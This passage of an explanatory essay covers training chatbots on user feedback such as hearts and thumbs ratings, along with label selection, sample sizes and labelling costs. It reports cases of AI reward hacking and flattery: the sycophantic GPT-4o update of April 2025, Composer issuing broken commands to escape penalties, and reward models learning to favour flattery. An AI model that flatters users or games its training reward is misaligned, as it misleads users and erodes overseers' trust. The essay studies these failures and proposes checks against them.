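A 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

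The goodbyes came from the training data, where users often left a heart as they ended a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye to users who had just typed gibberish, and said it again when they typed more. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

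The answers also became more cheerful, and the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answer length hardly changed. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores depended little on length.

Two other faults matter more for a tax chatbot. The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. On the rent question, it might help make answer B warmer, but it would not reliably score B higher than A.

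### Four biases in Meta's character chats

A second team at Meta decided against using such signals directly in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. The team also fitted models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. Predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up mostly agreed with the main reward model about which version was better. As training rewards, though, the predictions had four biases.

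Users often reacted late in an exchange. They tended to ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so models trained on these ratings scored a wordy answer higher than a useful question. A tax chatbot trained this way might stop asking an illustrator whether she also sleeps in the room where she works, which can affect whether she can deduct it as a home office.

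Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, where polite phrases and flattery are common. A reward model can therefore learn to reward the flattery itself. Nie and colleagues compare this with the problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative labels varied between tasks. Suppose users give nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down in romantic role-play, but equal numbers in image generation. If each task supplies half the labels, a model that always predicts a thumbs-up is right 70% of the time, regardless of the answer. A model that recognises the task could also learn to score romantic language highly, and would then reward a reply that flirts with a user who asked for a picture.

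Finally, the reward models relied too heavily on the user's earlier mood. A user who liked the first five answers may give a thumbs-up to a poor sixth answer.

Version 12 of the model made the team even more cautious. The reward model based on user traffic preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. The one based on internal traffic preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the measure of how widely people used the characters hardly changed, and the measure of activity per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The failure is weaker evidence against traces in particular, because these win rates came from reward models fitted to annotators' comparisons.

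The team kept predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up in a smaller role, as extra scores for ranking answers. Its software generates several answers to a user's message, ranks them by reward and these extra scores, and adds the best to the next version's training examples if it scores high enough. Choosing among a few answers from existing models gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the scores than a long run of reinforcement learning does.

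User conversations were also valuable as training questions. Training on conversations with the latest version rather than earlier versions raised use per active user by 10.6%. The team still judged each release by users' behaviour because its goal was engagement, so a character that kept a lonely user talking all night would score well.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT involved far more people, with 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

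OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a thumbs reward can favour flattery even when the main reward contains no error. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight.

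OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in a live test and seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because these ratings were also used in training, a good test result could not rule out a fault that users reward with a thumbs-up.

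Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could block a release even when live tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some models early, and weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A cautious developer could use thumbs-down to find conversations worth reading and leave thumbs-up out of the reward.

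Sharma and colleagues later found a similar pattern on Claude.ai, where conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at above-average rates. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's story of persecution, and in others it wrote personal messages that users sent and then regretted, sometimes telling the chatbot so. But most users who had acted on a false belief kept believing it, so waiting longer for their reaction would not have helped.

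### When behaviour is good evidence

Behaviour is much more useful when the user's action is close to what the developer wants. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

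$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the tool should stay silent when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss fewer bad ones. Every displayed suggestion also gets a label, which removes much of the bias in who reacts.

The same company trains Composer, an AI agent that writes code, partly on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live test, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The agent also learned to exploit the scoring. The training software originally discarded attempts with an invalid command, so the agent issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also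 put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

Meta's thumbs models had the opposite bias and undervalued clarifying questions. At both companies, the label for a question depended on how the software treated a turn that produced no reaction or no code. Jackson and colleagues corrected both faults. Their company tests for regressions before releasing each new version, as often as every five hours.

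Live behaviour can also contain information that finished work lacks. GitHub first used finished proposals for code changes to train a tool that suggests edits, but the resulting model was reluctant to touch unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning from such feedback. One of their examples is the ride company Lyft, which updates its matching of drivers and passengers from the results of earlier matches. They report over $30 million in additional yearly revenue. However, a completed ride is much clearer feedback than a heart reaction to an answer about tax.

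Even when users' behaviour is clear, the choice of which trace to learn from affects what improves. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a short-video recommender for the Chinese app Kuaishou. People spend longer on long videos, so to learn from watch time, its developers compare each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. If the user watched 17 of 20 such videos for no longer than the new one, the new video scores 0.85. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of 1, videos the user marked "dislike" get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

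The developers compared this reward with a reward model that combined several goals, and with using both. All three were live tests against the previous system. In the main app, the changes were:

| Measure | Reward model | User signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
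| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

In both the main app and a lighter version, user signals did best on time in the app, while the reward model did better on likes, follows, comments and forwards. The advantage in app time was only 0.03 percentage points in the main app, but the differences in comments and forwards were large. The test compares a reward based mainly on watch time with one that covers more goals, rather than users with hired raters, and each reward did best on measures close to the ones it was based on.

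The results also depended on which system had chosen the videos. Comments fell by 5.0% when the developers trained on user signals for videos that an older system had recommended, but rose by 6.4% when they added videos that the new system had recommended. In a separate test that sent all of a group's traffic to the new system, views of newly posted videos in the main app fell by 44.7%. Viewers can't react to videos they are never shown, so data on their behaviour can't reveal what they are missing.

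### What the user can check

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how long a small language model (0.6 billion weights) can keep learning from its users. The model shopped for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true result, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

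Another judge read only the customers' reactions and mistook polite disappointment for success. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the customer thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. In three of five training runs, scores collapsed to 3 or less after the model learned from one to three such misjudged failures on the first night.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The runs had continued to produce about two lessons a day, most of them correct, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

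Interpreting the customer's reactions more accurately could not help when the customer did not know whether the request had succeeded. In a customer-service test, a simulated customer asked for changes to bookings or orders but could not see the database. The judge correctly interpreted the customer's thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the judge's labels fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. Training on true results also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad labels may explain only part of the decline.

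Kongsilp advises trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified results where possible. He also suggests learning from purchases, returns and edits, which involve no politeness. The models were very small, all the customers were simulated, and the improved judge's instructions included an example close to the failure that prompted its design. But the point about the database does not depend on these details.

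### Checks before training on a trace

A team that wants to train the tax chatbot on thumbs, edits or follow-up messages can look for most of these faults beforehand.

1. **Write down what the user could check.** A thumbs-up on the rent answer may count towards clarity. It should not count towards legal accuracy unless she had a way to verify the law.
2. **Compare the people who react with everyone else.** The team should break the traces down by task, language and type of user, and limit how much any one group contributes. Weighting cannot represent people who never react, so a short follow-up survey of a random sample of them is still necessary.
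3. **Hide the answer.** The team can fit a second model that sees the conversation but not the answer. If it predicts thumbs-up almost as well as the reward model does, the labels mostly reflect the task or the user's mood.
4. **Score some planted answers.** These should include a useful clarifying question, a justified refusal, an unnecessary goodbye, and a flattering answer with the wrong tax rule. The reward model should also see short and long versions of the same advice.
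5. **Follow the missing labels through the software.** Someone should check what happens when the user closes the window, the chatbot asks a question or a search fails. A policy can learn to seek out any case that escapes a penalty.
6. **Test the forecast on past releases.** The reward model should predict how earlier changes affected the trace in live tests. Its scores should also agree with something outside the trace, such as a tax adviser's marks.
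7. **Start with a small weight and compare it with zero.** The team should stop if correctness falls or if reward models fitted to different data begin to disagree. It should then try the chatbot on a small random group of users, with at least one measure of success that played no part in training. The tax adviser needs the authority to stop the release, even if the users love it.

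## Getting the same result from fewer labels

The tax adviser who can stop a release has limited time, and most users never report what happened to their returns, so the labels a developer trusts most are also the scarcest. To use them well, the developer needs to know why training takes so many labels and which answers are worth asking about.

### Noise, variety and coverage

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied comparisons that chance sometimes flips, so that the worse answer appears as the winner. They adapted DPO to correct for the flips and proved that, for a simplified policy, the error after n comparisons is at most proportional to

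$$\frac{1}{1-2f}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where f is the share of flipped labels and d is the number of weights the policy has to learn. Halving the error bound takes four times as many labels. Noise is also expensive. To keep the same bound, a developer needs 1.6 times as many labels if chance flips 10% of them, and 6.25 times as many if it flips 30%. The formula applies only to random flips, not to mistakes that raters share.

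The number d represents variety. A chatbot that answers only questions about rent has far fewer properties to weigh than one that also covers pensions, inheritance and sales tax. Doubling d doubles the number of labels needed.

The bound also depends on *coverage*, how well the labelled answers represent what a good policy would write. Suppose the chatbot writes the correct answer B 5% of the time and the developer labels random pairs of its answers. Then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the pairs compare B with something else, so 1,000 labelled pairs include about 95 useful comparisons. If training on those raises B's share to 30%, the next 1,000 pairs include about 420.

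Kim, Yun and colleagues proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) that this effect can build up from round to round. If each round has enough labels, the total number grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so each tenfold cut in the policy's error adds the same number of labels. With a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, each tenfold cut can multiply the number by 100. This is a worst case for a simple kind of policy, and the gap between the two approaches depends on how one measures error. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a guarantee for fixed datasets in which a tenfold cut takes only ten times as many labels. Still, the argument for collecting labels in rounds helps explain why developers such as the Llama 2 team collect preferences in stages.

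Even with good coverage, each additional label adds less than the one before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The quality of the best picks grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing the number of labels from 20,000 to 200,000 improves the answers about 10% less than increasing it from 2,000 to 20,000. The pattern held when a third of the labels were flipped at random.

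When the curve is this flat, a method that improves the answers only slightly can replace many labels, so a claim of "ten times fewer labels" may reflect a modest difference in quality.

### What one more label would reveal

*Active selection* means choosing the pairs whose labels should teach the reward model most. Suppose two reward models fit all the labels so far equally well. One has learnt that raters like certainty, and it gives answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B. The other has learnt that raters like stated conditions, and it gives A a 10% chance. The expected value of the label is

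$$H(\bar p)-\tfrac12\big[H(p_1)+H(p_2)\big]$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two predictions, p̄ is their average, and H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice with probability p. The average is 50%, so the rater's choice is uncertain by a full bit. Even if the developer knew which model was right, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, because raters don't always choose the same way. The label is therefore worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Whichever way the rater chooses, the developer's confidence in the model that favoured that choice rises from 50% to 90%.

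Now suppose the pair consists of two copies of B that differ by a comma, and both models predict 50%. The choice again has one bit of uncertainty, but knowing which model is right would not reduce it, so the label would not help us tell which model is right. The same is true when both models predict 90%.

A single reward model that averaged the two would predict 50% for both the useful pair and the useless one. A developer who picks pairs with predictions near 50% would therefore waste many labels on pairs whose labels are essentially random. To look for disagreement instead, the developer needs several models, or one model that can represent its own uncertainty.

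The calculation measures what a label reveals about raters' choices. If raters prefer A because they don't know the rule about work rooms, the reward model will learn their mistake sooner with active selection. Since raters disagree over A and B, it would be better to send that pair to the tax adviser.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a language model with 9 billion weights using a method with four main parts.

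1. **Online updates.** After every 64 comparisons, the software adjusted the reward model and then the policy. The next comparisons therefore used answers from the improved policy.
2. **A small positive nudge.** The training signal for an answer was its predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance got +0.2 and its rival got −0.2. In earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the two signals would be +0.25 and −0.15. One possible explanation is that pushing an answer down doesn't determine what the policy will write instead, so too much pushing down can make odd answers more likely.
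3. **A model of its own uncertainty.** The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which added less than 5% to its size. All of them learned from the same labels but started from different random weights. They tend to agree about familiar kinds of answers and disagree about unfamiliar ones.
4. **Informative pairs.** For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The software requested a label for the pair on which the 100 networks' predictions varied most.

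One question was whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

This method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier work on active selection had reported reducing the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

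All the labels in the experiment came from a simulated rater. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. Its choices included some randomness, as people's do. The same reward model scored the final policies on 1,000 new questions, so the result shows how quickly the method learned one simulated rater's preferences. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, the test would have counted this as progress.

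The comparison also favours the new method because the offline version collected all its labels on the starting policy's answers, while many developers already collect labels in rounds. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that retrained every 25,600 labels, and it beat offline training too. A developer who already works this way should expect the new method to reduce the labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

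Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with one million labels matching one billion. They had 200,000 training questions, so this projection extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used. It is also sensitive to the shape of the fitted curves. If the curves still match the measured tenfold gain but the ratio of their exponents is 10% smaller, the projected gain falls from 1,000 to about 430.

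### When random pairs do as well

Active selection doesn't always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with DPO on fresh answers from the current policy, rated by AI judges. They compared choosing pairs at random with a method that first picks the questions on which the policy is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs among those with the largest predicted difference in reward. Selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each round took about 20 times as long.

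The selection method did have one benefit. In some runs with the weakest model, training on random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, and selection prevented this. The benefit was much smaller with stronger models.

These results are stronger evidence against that selection method than against Google DeepMind's. A large predicted difference often means that the model can already predict which answer will win, so the label adds little information. Oh and colleagues also trained without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues had found uncompetitive. The extra time would matter less with human raters, because collecting their labels would take up much of each round anyway.

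Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report gains between these extremes in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gave the policy a bonus for answers unlike those in past comparisons. After three rounds, it won 74.1% of comparisons in a narrow domain, against 72.5% for ordinary online DPO. On general questions, it won 92.8%, against 91.2% for DPO. A reward model supplied the labels here too.

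A developer can test whether selection helps by having the adviser spend half their hours on selected pairs and half on random ones, then comparing the policies trained on each half. The random pairs also give a better estimate of the reward model's accuracy on ordinary questions, because the selected pairs are unusually difficult or strange.

### Looking for a good answer in the wrong place

Some methods explore by having the policy write answers that might be very good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, showed how this can fail when the only feedback is comparisons.

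Suppose the chatbot could tell the illustrator that all of her rent is deductible, that none of it is, or that the work room's share is. Only the last answer is good, but the software's estimates of how "all" and "none" compare with "share" are uncertain, so it writes those two answers more often to reduce the uncertainty. The rater then keeps comparing "all" with "none". Those labels never show how either compares with "share", so the estimates remain just as uncertain.

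Li and Yan proved that an existing method has at least a 16% chance of staying in this trap for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards divided by β, the strength of the penalty for moving the policy. The trap can last about 11,000 rounds when that ratio is 10 and over 240 million when it is 20.

Always including an answer from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem, because if that policy mostly writes bad answers, the new answer nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round, and they direct exploration towards uncertain differences between the two. They proved that this avoids the exponential delay, but only in a setting without prompts, as if the chatbot had a single question to answer.

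People also work more slowly than these methods assume. Google DeepMind's software could update after every 64 labels because its simulated rater answered at once, whereas labelling companies deliver in weekly batches. If the developer sends the 1,000 most uncertain pairs, hundreds of them may reflect the same uncertainty, for example about rent. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes a method that builds each batch one pair at a time and gives a lower value to any pair that resembles those already chosen. Many people can then label the batch in parallel. In the paper's experiments, this method reached similar performance with significantly fewer comparisons.

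Active selection is harder to use with outcome reports. Suppose one model predicts that the tax office will accept 90% of returns based on answer A, and another predicts 10%. A report would provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right, but if only 5% of users reply, each request yields an average of 0.027 bits. The developer can choose which past users to ask, but should not give new users doubtful tax advice to learn from the result.

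### How many labels a test needs

After training, the developer wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for comparisons. If raters prefer the new version with probability ½ + δ, the test needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

comparisons, not counting ties. Here α is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and 1 − β is the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. Each z is the matching point on the normal curve. At the usual settings of 5% and 80%, the top of the fraction is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85. To tell a 55% win rate from 50%, the developer needs 7.85/(4 × 0.05²) = 785 comparisons. If raters call 30% of pairs a tie, he has to collect about 1,120.

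Outcome reports need a different formula, because each user sees only one version and the developer has to estimate two success rates. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, he needs

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

outcomes for each version. Telling 65% success from 60% takes about 1,500. If 5% of users report back, that means about 30,000 uses of each version.

| Difference | Comparisons, against a 50% win rate | Outcomes per version, against 60% success | Uses per version at a 5% response rate |
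|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 1,470 | 29,400 |
| 10 points | 196 | 353 | 7,060 |
| 15 points | 87 | 149 | 2,980 |

Higher statistical power requires more labels. For a test of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) estimates that about 114 labels are needed to distinguish 65% from 50% with 90% power. Lee's formula gives 117.

Small differences are common in practice. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 clear verdicts on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%, and the median pair among those six would need about 500 verdicts for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With 400 comparisons and a true win rate of 55%, a developer would miss the improvement about half the time, so an inconclusive test doesn't show that two versions are equal.

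An evaluator can sometimes reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing which questions to use. Suppose a quarter of the questions concern rent, and raters prefer the new version on 70% of those but have no preference on the rest. The overall win rate is 55%, which takes 785 comparisons to detect. On rent questions alone, 49 are enough. A small first round can show which questions to concentrate on, but the result of a rent-only test applies only to rent. Lee proved that if the improvement is spread evenly over all types of question, no way of distributing the comparisons will make up for having too few.

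Users who don't reply can still bias an outcome test. Randomly assigning users to the two versions makes the groups alike at the start, but the answers users receive can affect who replies.

### Two answers to two questions

Comparisons and success rates measure different things, so the smaller number (785 rather than 30,000) isn't enough reason to choose comparisons. A 55% win rate means that raters chose the new version's answer in 55 of every 100 clear verdicts, though its advice may have been wrong. A rise in success from 60% to 65% means that five more users in every 100 got the result they needed, whether or not anyone liked the answer.

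Suppose the new version corrects the rent rule in 5 of every 100 answers and leaves the other 95 unchanged. Each correction turns a rejected return into an accepted one, so success rises from 60% to 65%. If raters can't tell which rule is right, they choose between the old and new answers at random, and the win rate stays at 50%, so collecting more comparisons would not reveal the improvement. If raters prefer the smooth but wrong answer, the win rate falls below 50%, and a large enough test would give a statistically significant result in favour of the worse version.

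The reverse can happen too. If a new version explained every rule more clearly without changing any advice, raters could prefer it 55% of the time or more while the tax office accepted exactly as many returns as before. Users would still have benefited, but a count of accepted returns wouldn't measure that benefit.

When only a few answers have changed, the developer can check the advice with fewer labels. He can run both versions on 1,000 stored questions, discard the pairs with identical answers, and give the remaining 50 or so to the tax adviser.

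## Working out what each kind of feedback costs

Checking fifty answers is a small job for a tax adviser, but an hour of her time costs far more than an hour of a crowd worker's. To compare prices, the developer can start with the cost of one usable label:

$$\text{cost per usable label}=\frac{w\,t+s}{k}$$

Here w is the hourly pay, t is the time one label takes in hours, s is the amount spent per label on fees and checks, and k is the share of labels the developer keeps. Waiting, loss of privacy and demands on users' time are additional burdens that don't appear on any invoice.

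### Pay and time

Most of the difference in price between human labels comes from t and w. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people earning £9 (about $12) an hour labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, which pays for about 25 seconds of work. Comparing two long answers takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent 419 seconds on each pair of answers to a deliberately difficult question, which would cost $1.40 at the same wage.

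Other estimates are similar. Banerjee and colleagues estimated $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on a crowd-work project reported in 2022 that cost at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. Expert pay can explain the upper end. If a tax adviser charges $100 an hour, 419 seconds of her time cost $11.64.

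Asking for corrections need not take much longer. In the text-spans study, annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and described what was wrong. This raised the time per pair by only 9%, to 455 seconds, because reading the answers carefully already took most of the time. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which produced 9.4 extra training pairs on average. An adviser who writes a corrected answer herself might need 20 minutes, which would cost $33.

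AI labels are usually much cheaper than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic pairs cost 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, at July 2026 rates. About 99% of that went on judging, because the judge model voted 32 times on every pair. But the cost depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling an example costs at most a quarter of a cent with a model on the researchers' own hardware and 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro. Having three crowd workers label the same kind of example cost 41 pence in total, or about 18 cents per worker, which is half the price of GPT-5.2 Pro.

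The best available price for outcome reports comes from a 2026 field study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who collected 71 pairs of immediate and later ratings. They paid each of eight participants between $40 and $100, or $320 to $800 in total, so each pair cost between $4.50 and $11.30. The payment also covered a daily diary, which a developer could drop. The figure excludes staff time. If the introductory video call and later support took two hours per participant, a coordinator paid $40 an hour would add $9 to each pair.

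| Label | Price | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple AI label from GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | April 2026 |
| AI comparison with 32 votes | $0.01–0.02 | July 2026 |
| Simple crowd label | $0.08–0.18 | April and May 2026 |
| Simple AI label from GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 | May 2026 |
| Crowd comparison of long answers | $1.40 | 2025 timing, 2026 wage |
| Crowd comparison with faults marked | $1.52 | 2025 timing, 2026 wage |
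| Immediate and later rating of one use | $4.50–11.30 | 2026, before staff time |
| Expert comparison of long answers | $12 | 2025 timing, assumed $100 an hour |
| Expert rewrite | $33 | Assumed 20 minutes at $100 an hour |

Buying through a labelling company means placing a large order. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract, enough for 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons at $1 to $10 each. The companies favour large and well-known customers, and some have delivered what they promised only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action. A small tax firm would probably have to recruit its own raters.

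### Paying for labels that get thrown away

The share of labels kept after checking can change the price more than the wage does. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers dropped the unreliable workers but still had to pay them. Only 44% of the examples were usable, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100, more than the $68.75 for local students. Per 100 correct labels, the crowd was cheaper, at $59.82 compared with $85.13 for the students, but a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't pick out the correct labels. If a developer keeps 44% of comparisons, the price of each usable one rises from $1.40 to about $3.20.

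Expert labels need checking too. For *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in tax law graded 20 statements from answers to German tax exams. Their reliability was 0.367, where 1 means perfect agreement. If their errors are independent, the average of n evaluators has a reliability of

$$\frac{0.367\,n}{1+0.367\,(n-1)}$$

so the developer would need seven of them to reach 0.8, at $84 per item if each judgement costs $12. Twenty statements give only a rough estimate, and much of the disagreement concerned partial credit. Narrower questions would probably save more money than hiring six more advisers.

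Large projects employ some people just to check others' work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes projects for OpenAI that can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them review the others' labels and look for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Under an internal document, these reviewers must judge the overall pattern and keep their reasons for suspicion secret. They may not use AI detection tools, which are considered unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

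The contractors' employers have dismissed several people for using AI, and one contractor told Cox that colleagues lose their jobs over it "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it catches. When a rater has a chatbot make the comparison, the buyer pays the human price for a label that an AI could have produced for one cent. The data also carries the AI judge's biases, which the buyer may have bought it to correct.

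Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The noise formula from Chowdhury and colleagues implies that if saboteurs supply 5% of comparisons and always choose the worse answer, the developer needs roughly 23% more labels for the same error bound. The developer can catch many saboteurs by planting comparisons with an obvious answer. Planting one comparison in every 20 costs about 5% of the budget, and a rater who chooses at random has only a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

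### Costs to users

Users also give up some privacy when developers collect labels on real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that hundreds of contractors in OpenAI's review programme read ChatGPT users' conversations, summarise what each user wants, then rate and critique several possible answers. Among other things, they check whether the answers are sycophantic or present ChatGPT as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

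The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the user lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation. OpenAI uses software to remove personal information from conversations, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. The illustrator's question would be hard to anonymise, because her job, home and income are part of the tax problem.

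The tax chatbot's developer can reduce the loss of privacy by having one trusted employee rewrite common questions without personal details, so that no rater reads a real conversation. The rewritten questions will be tidier than what users type, so he should keep some of the vagueness and mistakes. An outcome report may reveal more than a conversation, since it can include a letter from the tax office, but the user knows she is sending it and can refuse.

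Follow-up requests also take up the time of people who never reply. At a 5% response rate, getting 600 reports requires 12,000 requests. If reading and dismissing a request takes 15 seconds, the 11,400 people who don't respond spend a total of about 48 hours on them.

Waiting longer for feedback can harm more users. The crowd workers in the sentiment study finished within two days, while the students took several weeks. According to Lambert, buyers of specialist labels in mathematics or coding have to book weeks ahead and cannot always postpone the work. Gebreegziabher and colleagues received their second ratings after about two days, but the tax office takes three months. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask about rent, half of them follow answer A, and the office rejects 60% of those claims. Each month spent waiting for evidence means another 300 rejected returns. If an adviser can already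 tell that A is wrong, the developer should correct it immediately and use later reports to check the correction.

### Whether AI labels make human ones unnecessary

In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness test, a human preference pair cost about 130 times as much as an AI pair, which helps explain why AI data did so well at equal budgets. Models trained on a $13,000 mixture of the two did no better, on average, than models trained on the better source alone. Not all human data helped, since preferences inferred from Reddit scores left every model worse than before training.

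AI judges can also match experts when experts have written the criteria. *PRBench* (2025) had AI models and experts decide whether answers to professional questions met each item in a rubric. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the three AI judges scored about 0.60 for agreement with experts, while experts scored 0.59 for agreement with each other.

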